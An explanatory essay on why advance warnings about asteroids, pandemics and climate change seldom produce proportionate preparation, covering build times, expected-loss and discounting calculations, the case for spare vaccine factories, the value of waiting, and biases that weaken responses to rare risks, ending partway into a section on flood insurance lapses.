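# Why advance warning of distant threats rarely produces proportionate preparation

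## The three threats and the warnings given about them

In December 2005 the United States Congress set NASA the goal of finding, within fifteen years, 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit, and one of that size could devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline. By April 2025 it had found about 45 percent, according to *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General.

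Much the same has happened with pandemics and the effects of climate change. Experts describe a danger years or decades ahead, officials often accept the description, and the protective work still starts late, stays small or never starts. Explaining why requires careful wording, because people use "warning" and "preparation" to mean many different things.

An *advance warning* is a credible public statement that a specific kind of harm is likely or possible, made early enough for preparation to reduce it. *Preparation* is anything done before the harm to prevent it or reduce its damage, such as building a telescope, stockpiling vaccines or building a sea wall. *Relief* is spending after the harm to help victims and rebuild.

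*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the harm it concerns. *Build time* is the time needed to put a protective measure in place after the decision to build it. If build time is longer than lead time, the measure will not be ready before the harm occurs. NASA announced NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope for the asteroid search, in 2019, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), a White House planning document. The NASA Office of Inspector General gives 2028 as the projected launch date and expects the telescope to need ten to twelve years of operation to reach the 90 percent goal. Counted from the announcement, the build time is about twenty years for the catalogue alone, which does not include any means of deflecting an asteroid.

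In 2008, Congress found that removing a collision threat would take "decades" and that procedures and resources "must be in place well before a collision threat becomes known". These findings are in the U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*. If building a defense takes longer than the warning allows, a government that waits for a definite threat will be too late, however fast it works.

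*Proportionate preparation* means spending up to the point where one more dollar prevents no more than a dollar of expected harm. By this standard, a government can spend too much as well as too little. NASA missed the deadline Congress set, but that does not show whether Congress asked for the right amount of preparation.

### Asteroids, pandemics and climate change

The harm from an asteroid depends mostly on its size. One about 18 metres across exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people. The National Science and Technology Council estimates that over 230,000 near-Earth objects are at least 50 metres across, big enough to destroy a dense urban area, and that up to 1,000 exceed a kilometre and could harm the whole planet. Astronomers have found about 95 percent of the kilometre-sized ones, and none of those is on course to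 hit Earth. Scientists began to treat impacts as a present danger after 1980, when Alvarez and colleagues blamed an asteroid for the extinction of the dinosaurs. According to *Risk to civilization*, a NASA workshop concluded in 1981 that the risk to civilisation was higher than some risks modern societies refuse to accept. A NASA study requested by Congress provided the first comprehensive modern analysis in 1992. Morrison (2005), who chaired the study, describes it in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*. It concentrated on objects large enough to cause a global disaster. In 2003 a NASA team recommended extending the search to objects as small as 140 metres, and the 2005 law adopted that threshold.

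A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads across much of the world, and a recent warning of one came only a few months before COVID-19. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) described "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had convened this board of fifteen political leaders, agency heads and experts the year before. High-level panels had already issued recommendations after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, and the Board found that governments and agencies had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. COVID-19 appeared by the end of 2019 and has caused an estimated 20 million deaths and trillions of dollars in economic losses, according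 to *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The Board had named a kind of disease and a scale of damage, but it had given no date and had not predicted COVID-19 itself.

Climate change raises sea levels, makes heatwaves hotter and more frequent, and brings heavier downpours. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. In 1990 the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the research, projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade over the following century if emissions kept growing unchecked. People can prepare by cutting emissions or by *climate adaptation*, which means making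 changes that reduce the harm from a changing climate, such as building higher sea walls or planting crops that tolerate drought. The shortfall in money is easiest to see in adaptation. *UNEP's Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (Watkiss, Butera and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developing countries will need $310 billion a year for it by 2035, compared with the $26 billion they received in international public finance in 2023.

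### Frequencies, trends and dates

The basic warning about asteroids is an estimate of how often they hit Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on five million simulated near-Earth objects of roughly 140 metres or more. The team followed each orbit for 150 years and counted three collisions with Earth. Three hits in 750 million object-years is a chance of four in a billion per object per year. Multiplying that by the estimated 22,800 real objects of that size gives about 9 chances in 100,000 each year, or one impact in roughly 11,000 years. The result is uncertain because it rests on only three collisions, and two or four would have given 6 or 12 in 100,000. Estimates that the team collected from 1941 onward range more widely, from 1 to 50 in 100,000. Over a 71-year human life, the new figure gives a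 little over half a percent chance of an impact somewhere on Earth.

Impacts come at random intervals, so next year is as likely as any other single year, and a long average gap is no reason to leave the matter to later generations. Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, said in ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) that without action a dangerous asteroid is certain to hit, and that "it may be tomorrow and it may be 100 years from now". Averages also mislead about how deaths would be spread over time. Morrison puts an individual's yearly risk of death from a globally catastrophic impact at around one in a million, but points out that this does not mean one person in every million dies this way each year. In nearly every year nobody does, and if such an impact happened, the deaths would come together.

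Astronomers can give a more specific warning once they have found a particular object. They know that Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres across, will pass within some 32,000 kilometres of Earth in April 2029 because they know its orbit. Their calculations allowed for a collision in 2068 until radar observations ruled it out in March 2021, according to *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre. The newsletter lists 2,195 objects with a non-zero and usually very low chance of impact, out of almost 43,000 known. Morrison expected a systematic survey to give at least several decades of notice, because it would usually detect an asteroid on one of its many harmless passes before the one that ends in impact. But a survey can give notice only of objects it has detected. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres across,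 on the day it flew by well inside the Moon's orbit. They found another, 2020 LD, only after it had passed.

Pandemic warnings are also given as frequencies, but rougher ones. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, a 2005 analysis, counted three influenza pandemics in the preceding century and assumed one every 33 years. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, or about one every 17 years, though each was far less deadly than COVID-19. The estimated rate can therefore double or halve depending on how a pandemic is defined. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids there are, but nobody can count the viruses that might cross from animals to people, so disease modellers simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics and see how often the bad ones occur.

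A definite pandemic warning comes when someone identifies an outbreak, and by then the harm has begun. *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2026) reports that vaccines took 17 months to reach affected low-income countries in the COVID-19 pandemic and almost two years in the mpox outbreak. With delays that long, only a vague warning, which gives a frequency but no date, provides enough notice. An official who waits for a more specific warning is in effect choosing to provide relief after the harm has begun instead of preparing for it.

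The climate warning consists of a trend and a rough schedule. The 1990 projection was for warming of 0.2 to 0.5 °C per decade, and the rate since then has been between 0.2 and 0.3 °C. An engineer can therefore estimate how much higher the sea will be in 2050 and plan a wall that is ready in time. The engineer cannot know which winter will bring the storm that tests the wall, so part of the warning is still a frequency, one that keeps getting worse. With a schedule, people can no longer excuse inaction by saying that the harm may never come. They are still tempted to delay, because the danger grows in small steps with no deadline, and waiting one more year always seems to do little harm.

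### From a warning to working capacity

A warning leads to protection only if six steps all succeed: someone must detect the danger, say so in public, convince others, reach a person with the authority to act, and secure funding, and then someone must build and maintain the capacity to respond. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, only about one warning in four would end in working capacity. Nobody has measured the real odds, and the steps are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how a society can be fairly good at every step and still usually end up unprepared.

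The asteroid record has an example of nearly every kind of failure. Detection failed at Chelyabinsk, where no one saw the object coming. The proceedings of the 1981 workshop were never published, although its conclusions shaped most of the later research. Belief in the hazard took longer still. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, the astronomer Morrison (2002) recalled that ten years earlier there had been "very little recognition or support outside this committee" for dealing with it.

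There may be no official whose job is to act on a warning. In 2008, three years after it ordered the survey, Congress had to instruct the White House science office to recommend which agency should protect the country from an object on a collision course. That provision is still in the U.S. Code. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, see this as a general problem. They argue that governments organised their ministries around older threats such as invasion and crime, and that the technical experts on newer ones mostly work outside government. Their article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but the 2008 provision fits their argument well.

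Preparation can go unfunded even after a legislature has accepted the warning and written a target into law. Clark (2010), in *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate*, reported from a National Research Council study that by January 2010, four years into the fifteen that the law allowed, neither Congress nor the administration had requested or appropriated funds to complete the survey. Neither better telescopes nor a more persuasive warning would have solved that problem. From outside, though, a lack of funding looks just like disbelief in the warning, because the equipment is missing in both cases.

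Capacity also decays after it is built. The Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico, whose 305-metre dish had measured 802 near-Earth asteroids by radar, stopped operating after a cable failure in August 2020 and collapsed that December. Astronomers used this kind of radar to clear Apophis as a threat. The 70-metre antenna at Goldstone in California, which has measured 488 asteroids, was under maintenance in November 2026, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board described "a cycle of panic and neglect" in public health, in which governments step up their efforts during an outbreak and forget them afterwards. The Board, whose own mandate ends this year, judged in May 2026 that "the world is not safer from pandemics" than a decade earlier, and asked governments to set up a permanent, independent body to monitor the risk.

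## How much preparation a warning justifies

Showing that a government is underprepared requires estimating the cost of the danger, how much of that cost a particular measure would remove, and the cost of the measure. Economists have made these estimates in most detail for pandemics. The same method applies to other threats, though the probabilities are less reliable.

### Expected loss, the value of a life and discounting

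The *expected annual loss* from a danger is the yearly probability of each possible event multiplied by its damage, summed over all events. A flood with a 1 percent chance of happening each year that would do $5 billion of damage adds $50 million to the total. Insurers set premiums this way. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, applied the method to influenza and estimated an expected annual loss of 720,000 lives and about $500 billion, or 0.6 percent of global income. Severe pandemics on the scale of 1918 account for about 95 percent of those expected deaths, so, as with asteroid impacts, nearly all of the loss comes in a few years.

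Earlier studies had counted only lost income and came to about $80 billion a year. Most of the difference comes from the value that Fan and colleagues put on lives. They used the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people will pay, or accept in higher wages, for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million as its main figure, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The value is lower where incomes are lower, because poorer people can pay less, so worldwide figures are far below American ones.

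*Discounting* reduces the value of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. The usual reasons are that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer to have good things sooner. Damage of $100 fifty years from now counts as $37 today at 2 percent a year, $14 at 4 percent and $3 at 7 percent. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies use rates across that whole range. When a threat is distant, the choice of rate can matter as much as the size of the danger.

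### The case for spare vaccine factories

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) used these tools to assess whether the world should build vaccine factories before the next pandemic. They first had to estimate how often pandemics occur. Large pandemics are too rare for a simple count to give a reliable frequency, so they followed a method from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021). The method estimates severity from a long record and frequency from a short one.

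Marani and colleagues collected 476 epidemics since 1600 and measured the intensity of each as deaths per year per thousand people in the world. They fitted a curve to the epidemics up to 1945, before modern vaccines and treatments could cut outbreaks short. The curve falls slowly, so very intense epidemics are rare but not extremely rare. Glennerster and colleagues estimated frequency from the last twenty years of the data. Seven of those years had a detectable epidemic, which gives a 35 percent chance each year. The curve implies that about 2.7 percent of epidemics are at least as intense as COVID-19. Multiplying the two percentages gives just under a 1 percent chance of such a pandemic each year, or one in about 105 years.

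This estimate is uncertain, because published figures for how often something like COVID-19 happens differ by a factor of about four. Marani and colleagues originally put a COVID-scale pandemic at one in 59 years, but they then found an error in their code, according to the page for their data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021). The journal's correction in March 2023 changed the figure to one in 129 years, and the figure for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza from one in 400 years to one in 879. Glennerster and colleagues used the corrected version. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) used computer simulations of outbreaks instead and got a yearly chance of 2 to 3 percent, or one in 33 to 50 years. They also expect respiratory pandemics to kill an average of 2.5 million people a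 year, more than three times the influenza figure from Fan and colleagues.

For each level of severity, Glennerster and colleagues added up the losses from deaths, lost output and lost schooling. They valued each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average. They estimated lost output from five past epidemics, including the 1918 influenza, SARS and COVID-19, and assumed that lost schooling rises in proportion to lost output. Deaths account for 73 percent of the total. Discounted at 4 percent a year, all future losses come to $17.8 trillion in today's terms, which is equivalent to losing 4 percent of that sum, or $712 billion, every year forever. The expected loss in the first year is lower, at about $427 billion by the team's formula, because the team assumes that losses grow with incomes, by 1.6 percent a year. The $712 billion figure reflects the larger losses in later years.

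A large expected loss does not justify an equally large budget, because no single measure removes all of it. The team examined factories that could make 24 billion more vaccine courses a year, using several technologies because many vaccine candidates fail. They would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to maintain. In the next serious pandemic, the world could then make enough vaccine for 70 percent of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than otherwise.

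The team compared this advance programme with current practice, in which governments start building as fast as they can once a pandemic begins. Up to the end of the next pandemic, the advance programme would cost $35 billion more, after discounting and subtracting the rent drug companies would pay to use the factories in years without a pandemic. It would prevent $539 billion more harm, for a net gain of $504 billion. Each extra dollar would prevent about $15 of harm, similar to the return political scientists have estimated for disaster preparedness in the United States.

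Glennerster and colleagues then changed their assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Expected annual loss ($ billion) | Net gain from the programme ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 712 | 504 |
| Pandemics half as likely | 356 | 293 |
| Pandemics twice as likely | 1,165 | 749 |
| No upper limit on severity short of extinction | 1,486 | 1,255 |
| Value of a life $1 million | 592 | 399 |
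| Discount rate 2 percent | 2,136 | 1,045 |
| Discount rate 6 percent | 582 | 328 |
| Vaccines can prevent 30 percent of the remaining harm, not 50 | 712 | 288 |

The highest loss in the table, $2.1 trillion, comes from using a lower discount rate, which gives more weight to later years, and not from deadlier pandemics. The expected loss in the first year is still $427 billion.

The upper limit on severity is a more serious problem. The fitted curve falls so slowly that average severity would be infinite without a limit, so researchers have to choose one. Glennerster and colleagues chose 100 million deaths, the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza. The $712 billion figure therefore depends partly on their choice of worst case. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* raises a related objection to another team's estimate of 3.3 million deaths a year. That estimate is almost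 ten times higher than it would be without the 1918 influenza, which happened before antibiotics were available.

The case for the factories depends much less on these choices than the loss figure does. Halving the upper limit on severity still leaves a gain of $402 billion. Waiting would become the better policy only if pandemics were twenty times rarer than the team assumed, with one on the scale of COVID-19 about every 2,100 years. The programme would pay for itself even without counting the value of the lives saved. Each of these tests changes only one assumption, and several could be wrong together. But if pandemics were half as likely, a life were valued at $1 million and vaccines could prevent only 30 percent of the remaining harm, multiplying the three effects would still leave a gain of more than $100 billion.

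By the standard of proportionate preparation, $60 billion may even be too little. In the model, spending half as much up front brings a net gain of $303 billion, and spending $113 billion brings $705 billion. More spending is worthwhile as long as the net gain keeps rising. The team kept to the $60 billion programme because a larger one might run into political limits and rising costs that the model leaves out.

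The United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, if it built its share of the factories and no other country joined in. That figure is probably too low, because the team valued American deaths at the world average. Brazil acting alone would gain $15 billion. Free riding, or leaving others to pay for a public good, can explain why countries build less than would be best for the world, but if these numbers are roughly right, it can't explain why a rich country builds almost nothing.

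### The case for waiting

An official can believe that a danger is real and still have a good reason to delay. The *value of waiting* is the benefit of postponing a costly decision until more is known. Suppose that preparing costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, and that the threat has a 20 percent chance of being real. Doing nothing costs 20 on average, so preparing now seems better. But there is an 80 percent chance that the threat is not real and the 10 is wasted.

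Now suppose the official waits for a signal and prepares only if it comes. Let *q* be the chance that a real threat gives a signal in time. If the threat is real, the official pays 10 with probability *q* and loses 100 with probability 1 − *q*. If it is not real, waiting costs nothing. The average cost of waiting is

0.2 × [10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 20 − 18*q*.

Preparing now costs 10. Waiting costs less on average if *q*, the chance of a timely signal, is above 10/18, or about 56 percent. If *q* is 90 percent, waiting costs 3.8 on average, so the value of waiting is 6.2.

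How reliable a later signal must be to justify waiting depends heavily on how likely the threat is. If preparation costs *C*, the threat would cause a loss *L*, and its probability is *p*, waiting is cheaper on average when the signal's reliability *q* exceeds (*pL* − *C*) / [*p*(*L* − *C*)]. When the loss is ten times the cost of preparing, the signal has to be about 56 percent reliable if the threat's probability is 20 percent, and about 89 percent reliable if it is 50 percent. If the probability is 10 percent, any chance of a signal favours waiting.

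The example also favors delay because it assumes that there are no false alarms and that late preparation costs no more than early preparation. If a quarter of the harmless cases also set off the signal, the threshold rises from 56 to 67 percent. If instead hurried work costs 30 rather than 10, the threshold rises to 71 percent.

The argument for waiting fails altogether when building takes longer than the time left after the signal. Suppose a sea wall takes ten years to build and the definite warning comes five years before the flood. The official cannot finish the wall in time and loses the full 100. Because *q* should count only signals that arrive early enough to finish building before the harm, it is zero here, however accurate the signal. Waiting then loses 20 on average, twice the cost of preparing now.

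Pandemics come close to this case, because the definite warning is the outbreak itself. After scientists detected COVID-19, it took roughly two years to make enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world. Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of that time to expanding production rather than discovering or approving the vaccines. Factories built after an outbreak starts still help with later waves. In the team's model, waiting to build them brings a net benefit of $231 billion, compared with $735 billion for building in advance.

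Waiting makes more sense for deflecting asteroids, since a good survey should find most dangerous objects decades ahead. A government could wait to build a deflection mission until astronomers find a threatening object, provided there would still be time to build it. But it would need to fund the survey now, because the survey supplies the signal. In the example, raising *q* from 50 to 90 percent cuts the cost of the best policy from 10 to 3.8, so the better detection is worth up to 6.2.

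Delay also avoids the risk of buying equipment that better technology later makes obsolete. Glennerster and colleagues allow for this by assuming that their factories could prevent only half of the remaining harm. That share would have to fall to 3 percent before the programme's costs exceeded its benefits.

### Several catastrophes at once

Governments hear many warnings at once, and Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that judging each one separately can give the wrong answer. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. People would give up as much as 40 percent of their consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent one of them. Preventing each one costs 35 percent, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

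Preventing both catastrophes is nevertheless a mistake. Paying for the first project leaves people with 65 percent of what they could otherwise consume, and a second cut of 35 percent reduces their welfare more than the first did. Preventing the second catastrophe is then worth only 33 percent of consumption, less than the 35 percent it costs. On Martin and Pindyck's welfare scale, preventing exactly one catastrophe scores highest, at −4.62, compared with −4.73 for preventing both and −5 for preventing neither.

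Under their general rule, the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of (1 + the sum of the benefits) divided by the product of (1 + each cost), with benefits and costs both measured in terms of well-being. Suppose there are three catastrophes, and preventing the first has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while preventing either of the others has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Preventing the first alone scores 2/1.5, or 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the second and third scores 1.41. A government that started with the most valuable single project and worked down its list would therefore miss the best set.

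Other dangers can also make a warning more important, because a society that expects to be poorer would be hurt more by a further loss. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 40 percent of their consumption to prevent the first catastrophe, but only 33 percent if the second did not exist.

Martin and Pindyck tried their rule on seven threats, using rough figures. With moderate aversion to risk, the rule implies preventing a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With high aversion, it adds a climate catastrophe and drops bioterrorism and storms. Several of the probabilities, such as the one for nuclear terrorism, are individual authors' guesses, and Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative. The list is not a guide to policy, because it depends on aversion to risk as well as on the probabilities.

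Martin and Pindyck's objection matters when projects take a noticeable share of total consumption, as with climate, where they assumed a permanent cost of 4 percent. It hardly applies to the vaccine factories, which take $5 billion a year to maintain, about 0.005 percent of world output, or to a telescope for finding asteroids, which costs even less. Martin and Pindyck note that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for projects that small, as long as there are not too many of them.

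### Dangers with no record

A catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases to count, so Shulman and Thornley start from guesses by the philosopher Toby Ord. They consider events that would kill at least 5 billion people. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from an engineered pandemic over the next hundred years. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that period at 5 percent. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent. The risk of at least one is therefore about 17 percent over the century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if it stays constant.

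They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the cut would save about 180,000 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if discounted for ten years at 7 percent, the highest official rate. The economist Charles Jones has made a related calculation for AI alone.

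Other writers defend such spending mainly for the sake of future generations, who could be far more numerous than people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think that argument goes too far, because it would require extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would reject them. Their own calculation does not depend on it, because about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that benefit alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

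The weak point is the assumption that the package cuts risk by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low bar. On their most cautious figures, the package breaks even at 0.062 points, or about 3 percent of the risk they assume. If Ord's guesses are ten times too high, the package has to remove a third of the real risk to break even, and if they are thirty times too high, it has to remove all of it. Errors of that size are possible. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, whose median answer gave natural pandemics a 0.05 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Ord gives 0.01 percent over the next century, a fifth as much, even though his category includes more than extinction, and no data can show which estimate is closer.

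For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley don't need to guess at the probability of disaster. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. If these pandemics come once a century, that cut would remove a fifth of the risk. It would remove about a quarter at the corrected rate from Marani and colleagues, and a tenth or less at the rate from Madhav and colleagues. People can still disagree about whether the measures would work that well, but the frequency comes from recorded epidemics and simulations. Nuclear war and AI have no comparable record, so the case for spending on them depends on guessed probabilities.

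## How people judge rare and distant dangers

Cost-benefit analysis starts with a probability, but many people never look for one. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) describes an experiment in which only 22 percent of participants sought probabilities before making a risky decision. People rely more on what has happened to them and what they can easily recall. Psychologists have tested these habits in the laboratory, and insurance records show how well the results apply to homeowners.

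### When experience leaves out the disaster

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a flood map that gives a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, or from their own experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two. In the study, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press them as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome each time, before choosing a button for a draw that counted.

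In one of the six problems, which resembles buying insurance, the students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, a slightly larger loss on average. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had sampled. Across the six problems, the share of students who picked the option with the better average payoff differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. In each problem, the students who had sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to those who read the odds.

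The main reason was that the students stopped sampling too soon. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, and in 78 percent of cases students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the insurance problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also influenced choices more than early ones.

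A house with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has a 74 percent chance of staying dry for 30 years, so about three in four owners who have lived in such houses that long have never seen a flood there. From experience alone, they would put the annual risk at zero. The others have seen at least one flood and would put it above 3 percent. The average of all these estimates is correct, but most owners' estimates are too low, so a majority vote would reflect an underestimate of the risk.

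Later work has confirmed the gap between description and experience. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They found small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare outcomes at close to their true frequency. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (2025), Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur cite analyses in which people gave too much weight to rare outcomes they had seen for themselves. If this is true outside the laboratory, people will neglect a danger until it strikes and then overreact.

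An advance warning is a description of a danger, so people should take it seriously at first, but a few years without the event could weaken its effect. In other experiments, people read the odds and then chose repeatedly, seeing the result each time. At first they preferred a sure loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but they switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds. Experience doesn't always outweigh a description, however. When Tiede and colleagues described one gamble and let people sample the other, people weighed the odds of both in the same way and favoured neither. But those were two different gambles, so the result does not show what people do when a warning and their own experience disagree about the same danger.

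### What comes easily to mind

*Availability* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read lists of 39 names to people. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 people who judged whether a list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, give the example of people who judge the risk of a plane crash by how easily they recall news of one.

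Flood insurance provides a large test outside the laboratory. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied 643 US floods over 18 years. The number of policies per person in flooded communities rose by as much as 9 percent, then fell back, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. Homeowners who used all the available flood records would have had almost no reason to react, because the government sets the price of insurance, which barely changes after a flood, and one more flood adds little information to the decades of records that most communities have.

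Flood insurance policies also increased in communities that had stayed dry but received the same local television stations as a flooded one. The increase was a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. It did not depend on how far away the flood was or on whether the two communities had similar flood histories. Availability predicts this pattern, because people were responding to pictures of a flood whether or not it had any bearing on their own risk. But even in the flooded communities, the number of policies rose by only 9%.

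Earthquakes can have a bigger effect on insurance purchases. In Oklahoma, up to 4 percent of homeowners had earthquake insurance before a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in 2011, and up to 18 percent had it three years later, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), an insurance trade publication. But earthquakes had become much more common in the state during those years, so some buyers were probably responding to a real increase in risk.

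### Costs now, benefits later

Governments discount future benefits at a constant rate of a few percent a year. Individuals discount the near future far more steeply. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how large a $15 prize would have to become for them to wait for it. The median answers were $20 for a month's wait, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years. People wanted a third more to wait one month, but their ten-year answer works out to an increase of only about 21 percent a year.

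This pattern can make people put off protective work forever, even when they think it is worthwhile. Suppose strengthening a roof costs $1,000 and then saves $150 a year for ten years. The owner values any cost or saving after the current year at 60 percent of its full amount. Doing the work now costs $1,000 for savings that seem worth $900, so the owner refuses. Doing it next year seems to cost only $600 for the same $900, so the owner sincerely plans to do it then. When next year comes, the cost is immediate again, and the owner puts the work off again. An owner with a constant discount rate would not reverse the plan in this way.

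People also respond weakly to the number of victims. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Participants were thus willing to spend about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second, apparently because they considered the share of victims saved as well as the number. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported a better-known result in 2007, that people give more to help one named child than to help anonymous victims, but a 2023 replication with about 1,000 participants found no such difference.

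Proportionate preparation requires a budget that grows with the number of lives it can save. If people's concern grows much more slowly than the death toll, they will support too little protection against the largest disasters. With influenza, the largest disasters matter most, because severe pandemics account for nearly all of the expected deaths.

### Six biases

Meyer and Kunreuther (2017), in *The Ostrich Paradox*, drew on this kind of research to name six biases that they blame for most failures to prepare for disasters. They illustrate each one with flood protection:

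| Bias | Meaning | Effect on homeowners | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Looking only a short time ahead | They reject work that would pay for itself, because the cost comes first | A long-term loan, combined with lower insurance premiums |
| Amnesia | Forgetting past disasters too quickly | They let their insurance lapse | Policies that run for several years and renew automatically |
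| Optimism | Underestimating the chance of being harmed | Insurance seems too expensive | Stating the risk over 25 years instead of one |
| Inertia | Keeping to the status quo when unsure | They put off the decision | Including flood cover unless the owner opts out |
| Simplification | Considering only a few of the relevant facts | They don't know their risk or what they could do about it | Clearer information, with examples of flood damage |
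| Herding | Copying other people | They go without cover if their neighbours do | Seals of approval for well-protected homes |

The remedy for myopia would help the owner with the roof. If the loan costs $130 a year and the work saves $150 a year, the owner is $20 better off from the first year. The remedy for optimism works only if people find a larger number more alarming. Meyer and Kunreuther suggest describing a "1-in-100" chance each year as a "greater than 1-in-4" chance over 25 years, although the correct figure is 22 percent, slightly less than 1 in 4.

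Meyer told Wharton Magazine that optimism is the most fundamental of the six biases, but that their importance varies with the situation. This makes the list hard to test, because almost any behaviour fits one of them. Optimism could explain why an owner never buys insurance, and amnesia could explain why another buys it and then drops it. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, objects more broadly that researchers have come to treat such biases as truisms. A useful test needs a case where a bias and a rival explanation predict different behaviour.

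### Why people drop flood insurance

Only about half of the people in areas with a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding buy flood insurance, according to *Who Holds on to Their Flood Insurance*, an article in the environmental-policy magazine *Resources*. Many who buy it soon drop it. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues followed 841,000 policies that began in 2001. After one year, 73 percent were still in force, after two years about half were, and after eight years 20 percent were.

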